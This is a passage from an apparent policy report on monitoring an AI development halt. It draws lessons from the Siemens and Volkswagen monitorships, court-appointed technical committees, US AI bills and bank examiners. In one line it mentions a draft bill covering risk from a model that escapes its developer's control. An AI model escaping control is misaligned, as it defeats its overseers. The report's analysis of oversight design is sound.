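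Later officials have mostly argued about that balance. In October 2018 Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, wanted monitors only where there was a clear need and a clear benefit, and thought they were probably unnecessary at a company whose controls already worked. But in October 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco withdrew any suggestion that monitors were to be the exception. Her fuller memo of September 2022 listed ten factors for prosecutors to consider and set no presumption for or against monitors.

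The procedures for selecting monitors changed much less than attitudes toward using them. *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) describes the division's new policy as much the same in substance as Benczkowski's, though it lengthened the ban on hiring a former monitor from two years to three. Galeotti's memo returned the ban to two years.

Galeotti's memo, which replaced the Criminal Division's memos of 2009, 2018 and 2023 but kept Morford's principles, remains the main guide to the division's practice. The title of the law firm Benesch's *The Exception, Not the Rule* (2025) sums up the shift. Prosecutors now consider four things: the risk of further crime that seriously harms US interests, whether another regulator can do the job, how good the company's compliance programme is, and whether the company can test that programme itself. They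 must also ask what a monitor would add, since the company's leaders must already certify the programme personally at the end of the term. Other parts of the department have separate rules. For example, Assefi's *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (2025) also covers candidates whom that division recommends to a court.

An AI developer could do well on this test and still be dangerous. It may have no criminal record, a large safety team and excellent paperwork. Galeotti's examples of serious harm include sanctions evasion, foreign bribery and tariff fraud, none of which resembles building a model too early. A prosecutor who followed the memo might conclude that a halted developer needed no monitor.

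In 2025 the department also released Glencore, a commodities trader that had pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation, from its monitors well before their term was up. Boeing agreed in 2024 to plead guilty to fraud and accept a monitor, but a judge in Texas rejected the deal that December, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor. In May 2025 prosecutors made a new agreement that required no guilty plea and replaced the monitor with a consultant hired by Boeing. The judge reluctantly dismissed the case in November.

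Boeing's case is the more worrying of the two for a halt. The judge wanted a stronger monitor but got a weaker one, because prosecutors could drop the charge and write a contract that did not need the court's approval. A consent decree is harder to escape, since only the judge can release the company from it. But a judge will usually be inclined to agree if the government and the company both want to end it.

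### Engineers in place of lawyers

Most corporate monitors are lawyers, and many are former prosecutors or judges. Thompson, Volkswagen's monitor, had been Deputy Attorney General. Lawyers are well suited to interviewing executives, reading policies and writing reports that will stand up in court. They can hire technical staff, and the larger monitorships do. But a lead monitor who cannot tell a safety experiment from the first stage of a training run will rely heavily on whoever explains the difference, and the person who knows the most about the run will often be a company employee.

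Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement with the US government and several states used another model. The decree created a technical committee of three software experts. The government side chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. They had offices at Microsoft and engineers of their own, and they could examine the company's source code and question its staff. Microsoft paid for all of this.

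One of the committee's main jobs was to check the technical documents that Microsoft had to give rivals so that their servers could work with Windows. Its engineers tried to build software from the documents and found many errors and gaps, which a lawyer reading the same pages would probably have missed. Microsoft had to rewrite much of the material, and the court extended the decree from 2007 to 2009 and then to 2011.

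The committee was good at finding problems but could not order changes. The decree also barred the use of its findings as evidence in enforcement proceedings and prohibited its members from testifying. These restrictions on evidence may have encouraged Microsoft's engineers to speak freely, but they would be a mistake in a halt order, where a judge needs to see the evidence within days.

The Google search case shows how slowly a technical committee can start, even when a court has ordered it. The government sued in October 2020 and won on liability in August 2024. According to a later filing by the U.S. Department of Justice, Judge Amit Mehta then rejected harsher remedies, such as a forced sale of the Chrome browser, and included a technical committee to help the plaintiffs enforce the milder ones. The judgment lasts six years, and Mehta expected the committee to need the first year to get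 started.

MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) reports that the committee's first three members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, were appointed on 21 January 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes the months that followed. The members, the plaintiffs and Google negotiated over contracts, confidentiality and legal protection until 30 March, 68 days after the appointment. Google sent its first draft of a separate agreement on access to source code in mid-April, and nobody had signed it by early May. The committee's first invoices took 20 days to be paid. The committee also asked Google for an interview with someone who understood the relevant security standards, but more than a month later Google had not given it a name.

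None of this need involve bad faith, and the committee spent part of the time hiring a controller and buying an internet domain. But restrictions on Google's contracts took effect on 3 February, eight weeks before the committee's members could begin work. During those weeks the plaintiffs had only their own powers to check compliance, and a halted AI developer could do a lot in a similar gap.

A court could avoid most of the delay by attaching the finished confidentiality and source-code agreements, the security plan and the first year's funding to the halt order. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust Remedy* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a blueprint for setting up the committee, though its contributors include people from DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, and other firms with an interest in the result.

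The committee has the right mix of skills. The judgment calls for experts in fields such as software engineering, AI and behavioural science, according to PYMNTS, and bars people who have recently worked for Google or its rivals. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* reports that the last two places went to Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive. Mehta has also handled disputes sensibly, telling the parties that the court would hear Google's significant objections but did not want to rule on every minor one. The committee has kept working while both sides appeal.

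A ban on people from rival companies would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Few people have managed a very large training run, and almost all of them have worked for one of the companies that a halt would cover. A workable compromise might be to put two or three academics or government scientists in charge and let them hire former industry engineers who have sold their shares and are barred from returning to the industry for longer than the usual two years.

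### The American bills

Each of the three main bills before Congress would provide some kind of outsider, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood in early December 2026.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the company | Government evaluators inside it | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
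| Main control | Federal safety standards; power to block release | Approval before a model's release | Evaluations; power to block dangerous models |
| Closest thing to a halt | Emergency orders; limits on the growth of capabilities | Refusing approval | Blocking a model |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a halt needs. Its evaluators resemble resident supervisors, and they would test models before the company used them, even internally. The Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing new models. A limit of zero would in effect be a halt. A company would surely argue in court that Congress had meant only to slow it down, and it might win, so the final text ought to mention a complete stop explicitly.

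The timetable is the bigger problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. In between, the Secretary could order a company to stop but would have no resident evaluators to check whether it had. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That description may be hard to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet.

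The MONITOR Act, despite its name, is mainly a licensing bill. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Requiring a licence to release a model gives the government strong control over products, but less control over a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers.

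Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

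The companies could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rules out paying more for a favorable result, but an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The bill would be even less useful for a halt, because its test concerns a model's release or use, and a halt is supposed to come before the model exists.

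The White House is moving faster than Congress to bring in outside auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors in place by January could later become the core of a monitoring team if someone other than the company took over their contracts.

State laws do less. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had passed, which suggests that states are unlikely to legislate for a halt soon.

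### European powers and the San Francisco lawsuit

The European Union already has some of the powers that Congress is debating. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation finds a serious risk, the Commission can make the developer reduce it, or restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

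The Commission's experts are similar to monitors, and the Commission can send them in without a prior offence. But the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer could also keep training in Texas and not sell the result in Europe. The Commission can make a forbidden model less profitable, which might be enough to stop some companies, but it cannot force an American company to stay halted.

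That leaves the advocacy groups' lawsuit in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the technology. The main statute lets a judge issue any order necessary to prevent an unfair practice, expressly including the appointment of a receiver. A judge who can appoint a receiver can presumably appoint a monitor, who would intrude much less.

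The groups first have to show that developing frontier models is an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, which is not obvious from the ordinary meaning of those words. Private plaintiffs under the statute must also have lost money or property because of the practice. Chief executives' warnings about human extinction are striking evidence of danger, but they are not evidence that anyone has lost money yet.

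If the groups win in a Californian state court, an appeal would automatically suspend an order that requires the companies to do something, but generally not one that forbids them to act. A ban on training would therefore probably stay in force during the appeal, but an order to admit a monitor and hand over the computing logs might not. The companies could then spend a year or more under a halt with nobody allowed inside to check it. The plaintiffs would do well to ask the judge to make the monitor's access a condition of the ban, and to negotiate interim access before anyone appeals.

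## Running a corporate monitorship: Siemens and Volkswagen

At most companies, a monitor appointed by a judge or prosecutor works in a yearly cycle. The monitor writes a plan, asks for documents, interviews staff, recommends changes and later checks whether the company made them. Siemens and Volkswagen are useful cases because a lawsuit over the Siemens monitorship and a set of public audits at Volkswagen let outsiders see part of this work, which is normally secret.

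### The yearly cycle

The terms of the Siemens monitorship, which the U.S. Department of Justice attached to its statement of the company's offences, let Siemens object at most steps.

| Step | Timetable | What Siemens could contest | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work plan | At least 60 days before each review | Any part of it, within 30 days | Prosecutors |
| Documents and interviews | Throughout the review | Requests for legally privileged material, or requests that broke local law | Unclear; prosecutors could ask again |
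| Report | Within 120 days of starting the review, or 180 with permission | The findings, through informal comments | The monitor |
| Recommendations | Adoption within 120 days | Anything too burdensome, unlawful, impractical, costly or "otherwise inadvisable" | Prosecutors |
| Follow-up reviews | Once a year, up to three times | The need for a third, if the monitor agreed | Prosecutors |
| Certification | With each follow-up report | Nothing specific | The monitor on the finding; prosecutors on what to do about it |

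The work plan tells the company what the monitor will examine and how. Prosecutors considered whether the plans were detailed enough to give Siemens notice of the monitor's movements, according to *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2018), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on the secrecy of the monitor's papers. Advance notice is courteous and probably efficient when the aim is to improve a company's accounting. Under a halt it would be a serious mistake, because a company that knows in September which data centres inspectors will visit in November can do its training run in a different one.

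During the review, the monitor could read documents, interview staff at mutually convenient times, watch procedures at a sample of sites and test the company's controls. A special office at Siemens handled the monitor's requests. If Siemens wanted to withhold something as privileged (broadly, confidential legal advice or lawyers' preparation for a case), it first had to try to satisfy the monitor. If that failed, the monitor could demand a written notice describing the material in general terms and giving the reason for withholding it. Prosecutors could then decide whether to ask for the material themselves, but the terms gave the monitor no power to take it.

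Siemens had 60 days after each report to object to a recommendation and propose another way to achieve the same purpose. Siemens and the monitor then had 45 days to agree. If they couldn't, the dispute went to prosecutors, as at Volkswagen. The prosecutors had no deadline, and the company could delay the change in the meantime. If the monitor noticed a bad practice on the first day of a review, 225 days could pass before the dispute reached prosecutors, even if everyone met the deadlines.

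The terms also required the monitor to report any new bribery promptly to Siemens's general counsel or audit committee, and to prosecutors as well if it might be a significant violation. The monitor could go to prosecutors first only where telling the company would be inappropriate. Telling the company first makes sense when headquarters wants to clean up a distant branch. At a halted AI developer, the people told first might be the ones who ordered the prohibited training run, so a halt monitor should report to the court no later than to the company.

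### Siemens, 2008 to 2012

Siemens pleaded guilty on 15 December 2008 to failing to keep accurate books and adequate internal controls. In a parallel civil case, the SEC alleged at least 4,283 corrupt payments worth $1.4 billion. Siemens (2008) put the fines and penalties from that day's settlements in Munich and Washington at about €1 billion.

Siemens's plea agreement named the monitor, Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister. The Department of Justice also had Siemens retain an American lawyer, Joseph Warin, to advise Waigel on US anti-bribery law. Naming Waigel in the agreement saved the months that prosecutors now spend selecting a monitor. Even so, his team did not meet prosecutors to discuss the first work plan until 1 April 2009, and the first report came on 5 October, 294 days after the plea.

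The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2017) quotes the government's tally of the team's work over the four years: reviews of activities in 20 countries and narrower checks on 19 more, over 51,000 documents, meetings with 2,300 employees, and the equivalent of more than 3,000 auditor days on financial studies and tests. But Siemens had roughly 350,000 employees in about 190 countries. The team met about one employee in 150, and the financial testing would have occupied three or four auditors full time. That sample was reasonable for judging the controls but would not find every bribe.

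Waigel made 152 recommendations on subjects such as financial controls, training and the risks of working through middlemen, and Siemens adopted all of them. He made 114 in the first year, which left most of the remaining time for checking. Siemens may have adopted every recommendation partly because the terms encouraged Waigel to discuss findings with the company as he went along and take its comments into account. He could have softened or dropped a recommendation that Siemens strongly opposed before it reached a report, and outsiders can't tell whether he did.

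Waigel also certified the company's compliance every year, and prosecutors let the monitorship end on schedule in December 2012.

### The lawsuit over Waigel's reports

For years, outsiders could see very little of this. In July 2013 a reporter at 100Reporters, a nonprofit investigative news organisation, asked the Justice Department for the monitor's papers under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, subject to nine exemptions. The department refused to release anything. 100Reporters sued the following year, and Siemens and Waigel joined the case to argue for secrecy. The department then released about 500 pages, many partly blacked out, and withheld another 4,293.

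Judge Rudolph Contreras read one of Waigel's work plans and one of the annual reports in private. He found that the work plan consisted mostly of general descriptions of what the monitor had done and would do next, although the department and Siemens had described the plans as full of commercial information. In June 2018 he ruled that the department could black out only the plan's section on particular countries. The department could, however, withhold most of the contents of the annual reports, including the monitor's assessments and recommendations.

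Contreras reasoned that companies open their files to monitors on the understanding that the contents will stay confidential, and that they would withhold more if they expected the contents to become public. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also treated Waigel, the monitor Siemens had hired, as in effect an adviser to the government, so his reports could count as part of the government's internal deliberations. Five years after the first request, the public could learn how he had planned his work but little about what he had found.

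100Reporters still had more success than most who seek monitors' reports. Matt Kelly, who publishes a newsletter on corporate compliance, told the organization that he had seen only one other monitor's report become public in 17 years. In *Leopold v. DOJ*, a journalist and BuzzFeed asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to release a thousand-page report that HSBC's monitor had written about the bank in January 2015. More than ten years after the report was written, the court ruled that the Justice Department could withhold it.

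### Resellers in China

The most revealing evidence about Siemens came from other confidential documents and a former employee. Siemens sold medical equipment to state-owned Chinese hospitals partly through import and export companies, which bought the equipment from Siemens and resold it to the hospitals. If a reseller charged a hospital far more than it paid Siemens, some of the difference could go to the hospital official who arranged the deal. Similar middlemen had been central to the original scandal.

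Siemens had software for vetting its business partners, but in 2008 it decided to exempt many resellers. Waigel's first report, in October 2009, recommended that Siemens review its controls over business partners, especially resellers. The Justice Department blacked out all 114 first-year recommendations before releasing the report. The public knows about this recommendation only because Meng-Lin Liu, a former compliance officer at Siemens's healthcare business in China, disclosed it.

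Siemens assembled a review team in November 2009, and Liu told it that high-risk companies were escaping the checks. In January 2010 the team recorded worrying signs of its own. Hospitals were choosing which reseller Siemens had to work with, and some resellers were former purchasing departments of the hospitals they supplied. The team noted that Siemens was reconsidering the exemption.

In June 2010, two senior compliance officers sent a memo that kept it. Siemens dealt with these resellers in four ways, and three of them required no vetting if the customer or a dealer had brought in the reseller. The officers acknowledged in a footnote that Siemens could not rule out dealings "under the table" between a reseller and a hospital.

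Liu had compared the prices and concluded that the difference was paying for bribes. After he raised this with senior managers, Siemens took away his responsibilities and he lost his job. Liu called it retaliation, while Siemens says he signed a mutual termination agreement. An American appeals court rejected his retaliation claim in 2014 because the US law he relied on did not apply to events abroad. A halt order that relies on whistleblowers should therefore explicitly protect staff in foreign offices.

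In November 2010 Liu emailed his account to Waigel and to the company's compliance department. It is unclear whether Waigel received it or what he did about it. Waigel had certified the compliance programme the month before, four months after the memo. In October 2011 he concluded that Siemens had fully implemented every first-year recommendation. As 100Reporters points out, this was literally true, because he had asked for a review and Siemens had held one.

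Bribery allegations continued. A Chinese court verdict records a hospital president's confession that, in the year the monitorship ended, a Siemens manager had offered 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for help in winning bids. In 2013 Siemens China's most senior sales manager emailed dozens of senior staff about the gap between what hospitals paid and what Siemens received, and asked where the money was going. 100Reporters found public records suggesting that hospitals were still buying Siemens equipment through resellers at vastly inflated prices during the Covid-19 pandemic.

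Siemens declined to answer detailed questions. It told 100Reporters that its compliance system was "adequately conceived", pointed to Waigel's favourable verdict, and said it was making extensive efforts to eliminate corrupt practices in China. It also said that it acts when it finds misconduct by distributors, and may stop working with them. Waigel said he could no longer remember the details.

The evidence has weaknesses. Liu and the sales manager had both fallen out with Siemens, which had sacked the manager over alleged corruption. An exemption from vetting is not itself a bribe, and a company with 350,000 employees will always have some corrupt ones. In 100Reporters' *Siemens Confidential*, Hartmut Berghoff, a historian who has written extensively about the company, says that Siemens completely restructured its compliance work and that its chances of uncovering violations were incomparably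 better than in 2007. The article also reports that internal complaints rose from 539 in 2008 to 715 in 2012 while disciplinary sanctions fell from 909 to 266, which might mean that Siemens had become more lenient or that it had finished punishing people for the old scandal.

The June 2010 memo is harder to explain away because it shows that, in the middle of the monitorship, compliance officers reviewed a known channel for bribes and did not close it. The company still received a fully positive assessment.

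Much of the trouble comes from recommendations to "review" a practice, because a company can review it, decide to keep it and truthfully report that it has done what the monitor asked. Recommendations to "assess", "consider" or "strengthen" have the same defect. If a halt monitor recommends that a developer review who can start large training runs, the developer can comply without changing anything. An order that the computing system reject any large job lacking written approval would require a specific safeguard, and the monitor could test it in an afternoon by submitting an unapproved job.

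A custodian could have cancelled the reseller exemption the day they learned about it, without having to recommend the change to anyone. But they would still have had to learn about it, and the people who knew were compliance officers who had decided it was acceptable.

### Volkswagen, 2017 to 2020

Larry Thompson's reports to prosecutors as Volkswagen's monitor under the criminal plea were confidential, but his yearly reports as the company's auditor under the civil consent decrees were public.

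Most of what outsiders know about Thompson's difficulties comes from the public reports. In August 2018, about 14 months after taking up the post, he disclosed that he disagreed with some of the company's claims to legal privilege, so it was still withholding material he thought he should see. Reuters' *Volkswagen's compliance monitor urges greater transparency* (2018) adds that the dispute also involved the use of privacy rights to withhold information. The company's earlier guilty plea had included a count of obstruction of justice, according to NAFUSA's *Larry Thompson Appointed Independent Compliance Monitor of VW* (2017). Volkswagen promised to provide information better and to discuss the matter with him more often. That November he praised the company's cooperation, so the relationship had evidently not broken down.

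Volkswagen had a department to manage what reached the monitor. Its head, Thomas Meiers, describes the system with some pride in *Volkswagen*, an article for Ethisphere magazine. The department tracked every document that went to Thompson's team and involved data protection and legal experts. Its staff attended every interview. Employees had guidance, such as a checklist or handbook, on ensuring their statements were true, complete and backed by documents. Senior managers from different parts of the company each worked with a section of Thompson's team, helping its members understand the business and phrase requests so that the right unit could answer them.

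Much of this was probably helpful. Volkswagen had 670,000 employees, and a lawyer from Atlanta would not have known which of them to ask. Meiers also writes that a member of the group's board was responsible for each recommendation, and that he never saw anyone try to save money on carrying one out. Still, an engineer who wanted to tell the monitor something awkward would have had to do it with a colleague from the coordination department in the room, or find a way around the system.

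Thompson's team was large, though its exact size is hard to establish. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and Team Complete Monitorship* names 20 people including him, mainly from law firms, and also credits unnamed auditors and specialists in emissions, fraud and risk management. Wilson, the deputy monitor for emissions, had also monitored Duke Energy's clean-up of coal ash.

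The number of recommendations is also hard to establish. As auditor, Thompson identified 176 corrective actions in 2017 and another 240 in 2018, but he gave no further detail in public. His recommendations as monitor went into three unpublished reports, which Volkswagen dates to March 2018, February 2019 and November 2019. The company says it introduced nearly 300 new or revised internal rules during the monitorship. These figures are not interchangeable, since one recommendation might lead to ten new rules or to none.

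Volkswagen took a long time to get from rewriting its rules to testing whether they worked. In November 2018, roughly 17 months after Thompson's appointment, *Still a 'lot of work to do' for VW after diesel scandal* (Shalal, 2018) reported that testing was about to begin. By October 2019 the company needed more time, and the Justice Department and Thompson gave it 90 extra days to test its measures and fix any that failed. This moved Thompson's certification report to July 2020 and the end of the monitorship to September. The extension is mildly reassuring because it suggests that certification was not automatic.

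On 14 September 2020, Thompson and Volkswagen announced that the company had met its commitments. Thompson had finished his third and last audit in June, and Volkswagen reported that the audit found no new violations of the civil settlements.

### What the certification covered

Thompson had to judge whether Volkswagen had designed and implemented its compliance programme reasonably well to prevent and detect breaches of anti-fraud and environmental law. A favourable verdict from someone who spent three years there with a large team is useful evidence that a future cheat would probably face more obstacles and more colleagues willing to report it. It does not show that nobody was cheating, or guarantee that the controls will still work after the monitor leaves.

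Controls can lapse quickly after a monitor leaves, as they did in a small way at Siemens. From autumn 2014 to spring 2015, less than three years after Waigel left, several of the company's whistleblower websites could not accept reports. The company fixed them after journalists at 100Reporters asked about the problem.

Volkswagen's monitorship also had a large gap in coverage. Thompson's mandate as monitor entirely excluded Porsche and its North American arm, although the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017) lists both as defendants in the government's civil case over emissions. There may have been good legal reasons for this, but a halt on AI development could not include a similar exception, because the developer could move its researchers to the exempt subsidiary and continue the work there.

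The Siemens agreement handled a related risk better. If Siemens sold its whole business, or all or most of any of its 17 main divisions, the sale contract had to bind the buyer to the same obligations unless prosecutors agreed otherwise. A halt order should do the same for sales of computing clusters, transfers of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and spin-offs of research teams.

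### Access, information and publicity under a halt

Slow access did limited harm at Siemens and Volkswagen, because improving accounting and culture takes years anyway. A monitor overseeing a halt can't wait for access, so the order should name the systems the monitor can read, and the access should be working before the halt begins. If the company later cuts it off, the affected cluster should stop running until access is restored, which would give the company's lawyers a good reason to settle disputes quickly.

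Attorney-client privilege should be a smaller problem than it was at Volkswagen. It protects confidential communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so sending a lawyer a record of which chips ran which job does not make that record privileged. Staff messages are harder, because a company can include its lawyers in almost any conversation about what the order permits. A special master could review disputed messages within a day or two and pass those that are not privileged to the monitor.

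A custodian can get access to privileged documents more easily than a monitor can. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee controls the company's legal privilege, and courts have generally taken the same view of receivers. A receiver at Volkswagen could probably have read the disputed documents without permission, while Thompson could only disagree with the company's decision to withhold them.

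A halt monitor should still want a department like Meiers's, because an outsider who asks an AI developer for "all large experiments" will get a poor answer unless someone explains how the company labels them. The department should act only as a guide. The monitor's team should copy logs directly from the source and be able to talk privately to any employee.

The case for secrecy is also weaker under a halt. Contreras reasonably argued that companies volunteer less if they expect publication, and a monitor trying to understand a company's culture needs people to volunteer information. A halt monitor depends less on candour because much of the evidence comes from machines. The developer does have secrets to protect, but Thompson's audits show that a monitor can disclose a dispute without publishing the documents. A halt monitor could publish monthly counts of the large jobs approved, the requests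 refused and the access disputes still open. Rivals would learn almost nothing from these figures about how to build a model, and outsiders could see whether the number of open disputes was growing.

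## Stationing permanent supervisors: how bank examiners work

Federal examiners are stationed at large American banks before anyone has accused the bank of wrongdoing, and they stay indefinitely. Theo Waigel and Larry Thompson, by contrast, each arrived after a scandal, worked on terms the company had signed, and left within four years. The government has sent examiners into banks since 1863, so economists have had several chances to measure what happens when examiners leave.

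### Access, staffing and fees

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, supervises the holding companies that own most large banks, along with some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most of the other state-chartered banks.

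By statute, an OCC examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The examiner doesn't need the bank's consent, because a bank accepts examination as a condition of its charter and deposit insurance. Refusing to open its books is by itself a legal ground for appointing a conservator or receiver. Volkswagen faced no consequence as severe when it withheld documents from Thompson.

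Regulators maintain that their right of access covers legally privileged documents too. Some banks' lawyers dispute this, but a 2006 federal law removed one of the main reasons to resist by letting a bank show a privileged document to its supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else. A halt statute could adopt that rule almost unchanged.

At the largest banks, examiners have desks in the building. Banking Exchange's *Beneath the resident examiner shift* explains that the agencies first stationed them there to observe the bank's daily work. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, says a regional bank has dozens of full-time examiners and the very largest have hundreds, with a dozen or more examinations under way at any time. These figures are anecdotal and come from a group that wants less supervision. They are much higher than Bennett's 15 to 20 per bank,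 but that count covered only the Fed's dedicated teams.

A resident team reads the bank's internal risk reports, talks to its managers, samples loan files and checks the models the bank uses to estimate losses. It also plans and carries out examinations of particular businesses within the bank. About once a year the examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, a system known as CAMELS. The bank is not allowed to publish its rating. A poor rating raises its deposit insurance premiums, and the bank may need approval to change its directors or senior managers.

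Banks pay for much of their own supervision. The OCC charges them fees based on their size, the FDIC draws on deposit insurance premiums, and the Fed relies mainly on income from its own investments. The OCC alone spent $965 million on supervision in its 2019 financial year. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who oversaw supervision as a Fed governor after the 2008 financial crisis, points out that none of the three agencies needs a yearly budget from Congress. A bank therefore can't negotiate its examiners' budget, and legislators who dislike a supervisor can't use the yearly budget to cut its funding.

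### From private criticism to closure

Most criticism stays private. The usual steps, from mildest to most severe, are as follows.

| Step | Public? | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in a meeting or letter | No | Managers learn of a concern |
| Matter requiring attention | No | The bank is expected to fix a stated problem |
| Lower rating | No | Higher premiums; obstacles to mergers and new businesses |
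| Memorandum of understanding | Usually not | The directors promise specific changes |
| Cease-and-desist order | Usually | A legal duty to change, with fines for disobedience |
| Fines and removal of officers | Usually | Personal penalties; possible ban from banking |
| Conservatorship or receivership | Yes | The managers lose control, and the bank is often sold or closed |

A matter requiring attention is a written notice that carries no immediate penalty. Banks usually comply because they know tougher action can follow, and because they need the same regulators' approval for other things. Tarullo observes that a bank with a merger pending may become much more diligent about old complaints.

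The intermediate penalties are fairly new. In the nineteenth century the OCC could put a bank that broke the rules into receivership, but it had few milder penalties. Closing a bank over a modest breach would have deprived a town of credit, so the OCC often let breaches pass. Congress added cease-and-desist orders and the power to remove officers in 1966, and civil fines in 1978. A court that could respond to a violation of an AI halt only by replacing the company's management would face the same problem, and might well overlook a fairly small training run.

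To impose a cease-and-desist order that a bank contests, the agency must file charges and normally hold a hearing 30 to 60 days later. In an emergency, it can issue a temporary order that binds the bank on receipt, and the bank then has ten days to ask a court to block it. No examiner can issue a temporary order alone, but the power is close to stop authority. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, it requires the activity to stop before any dispute over the stop is heard.

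Congress also removed some of the regulators' discretion after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Regulators must now classify banks by their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and impose set restrictions as that capital falls. When a bank's tangible capital drops to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to appoint a conservator or receiver.

That is an escalation ladder in the strict sense, because Congress fixed the responses in advance. But capital is a late signal, and a bank can report plenty of it days before failing. The amount of computation in a training run would be a better trigger, because the machines record it as the run proceeds.

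### Natural experiments with fewer examiners

The effect of bank examiners is hard to measure because regulators send more of them to riskier banks, so a simple comparison could make examiners look like a cause of bank failures. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which banks lost their supervisors for reasons unrelated to the banks themselves.

The best such case began in 1983, when the Federal Home Loan Bank for five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The bank supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly financed homes. Texans had wanted the move since the 1950s, and the stated reason was better transport. Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally had no more than three thrifts.

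Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those in the rest of the country before and after the move:

effect of losing supervisors = change inside the district − change outside it

All these thrifts followed the same federal rules throughout, so the comparison separates the effect of supervisors from the effect of regulations. With controls for local conditions and the thrifts' own finances, the share of assets in riskier property investments rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points, which was large for an industry whose capital averaged about 3.5% of assets. The unsupervised thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster.

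The thrifts' reported capital improved slightly, but the improvement came from accounting devices, such as counting goodwill or deferring losses. Without them, capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to thrifts elsewhere. Supervising a halted developer through its own summary reports carries the same risk, because the reports may improve while the developer's conduct gets worse.

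In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week round of intensive examinations. Examinations rose to more than three times their 1985 level, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The extra risk-taking stopped growing once the borrowed staff arrived, even though they knew nothing about the local thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the gap in supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the insurance fund about $5.4 billion. Thrifts that failed in the district had also been more likely to stay open for a year or more with too little capital.

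The collapse in oil prices in the mid-1980s hurt Texas badly, but it does not seem to explain the thrifts' extra risk-taking. Thrifts in Arkansas also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state produced much oil. Commercial banks in the same district, which had different supervisors, showed no similar change.

This is strong evidence that supervisors restrain firms, at least when the alternative is almost no supervision. It is weaker evidence that they could enforce a ban, because the study measures average changes in mostly legal lending, whereas a single training run could break a ban.

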